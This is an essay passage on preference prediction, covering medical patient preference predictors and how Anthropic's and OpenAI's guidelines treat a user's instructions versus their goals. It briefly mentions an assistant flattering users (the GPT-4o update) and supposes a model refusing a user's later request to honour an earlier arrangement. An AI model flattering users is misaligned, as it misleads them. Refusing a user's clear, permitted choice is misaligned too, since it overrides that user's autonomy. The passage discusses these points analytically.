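The practical need to predict preferences is strongest in medicine, where some patients can't be asked. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes the *patient preference predictor* that Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014. They suggested surveying many people about their backgrounds, values and treatment preferences, then using the results to estimate what a patient who can no longer decide would most likely choose. Treatment preferences correlate with characteristics such as age, religion and education.

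Georg Starke and colleagues describe a first version of a patient preference predictor in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They built it with machine learning, using data from 1,811 people in Switzerland who had taken part in a large survey of health and ageing. According to Code & Cure, a podcast about medical AI, the study suggests that such a model might predict a person's wishes about resuscitation better than their partner.

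AI predictions of patients' preferences are usually compared with those of relatives, who are often wrong. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* puts relatives' accuracy no higher than chance, which seems too low. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives predicted correctly 68% of the time. A model could improve on that and spare families some distress. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* notes that relatives often find these decisions very stressful.

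However, a more accurate model of this kind does not necessarily forecast life with an illness any better. If the healthy people in such a survey wrongly imagine that life on dialysis would be miserable, a model trained on their answers will predict that they would refuse dialysis. Its accuracy score will be high because it reproduces their stated preference, along with any forecasting error behind it.

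*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* also notes that a model may predict a patient's present preference about a future condition without predicting what the patient will prefer when it arises. The article cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably. It still describes the predictions as useful for part of a decision, since relatives also have difficulty predicting later preferences.

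Whether this is a defect depends on what the doctors want to know. Under the legal and ethical standard of *substituted judgement*, a representative tries to decide as the patient would have when she was last able to, and a model trained on earlier preferences is meant to predict that decision. Researchers could instead train a model on what patients report after treatment, to predict what patients will prefer once they are living with the outcome. But patients who can no longer communicate can't supply those reports, so the training data would have to come from people in better health than the patients whose preferences the model predicts.

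### What developers tell their models to do

Developers also have to decide how an assistant should act on its predictions. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic distinguishes a user's immediate desires from the final goals behind them, and asks Claude to interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, if a user asks Claude to fix one bug in a program, it should point out any others it notices, because the user probably wants the whole program to work.

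Anthropic also asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and to give weight to their long-term well-being. It considers reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. It also says that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, a test that is relevant to the chocolate-praising assistant.

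The 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* tell models to consider the purpose of an instruction as well as its wording. If a request seems to conflict with the user's broader goals, the model should point this out and then respect the user's wishes. OpenAI also tells models not to flatter users, and in October 2025 it added a section on supporting people's relationships with others and not encouraging emotional dependence on the model.

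Under either document, the office worker's assistant could reasonably mention that she will have just had lunch, then order the bar if she still wants it. Neither developer treats a prediction that she will prefer an apple as enough to overrule a clear order. Horter and colleagues cite their earlier study in which people sometimes preferred a machine to follow the intention behind an instruction rather than its literal wording.

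Alice's request is harder. When she asks for fast food on Friday, Anthropic's constitution gives Claude reasons both to respect her decision and to consider her long-term interests, and leaves Claude to weigh them. In the *Model Spec*, a later instruction normally replaces an earlier one from the same user. Read literally, that rule would let Friday's request cancel the arrangement, even though the arrangement was meant to stay in force despite such requests. A model that followed the spirit of her first instruction might refuse, or at least remind her of the arrangement.

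Both documents describe how developers want their models to behave, which is weak evidence of how the models do behave. OpenAI told its models not to flatter users in the February 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, two months before it released the GPT-4o update.
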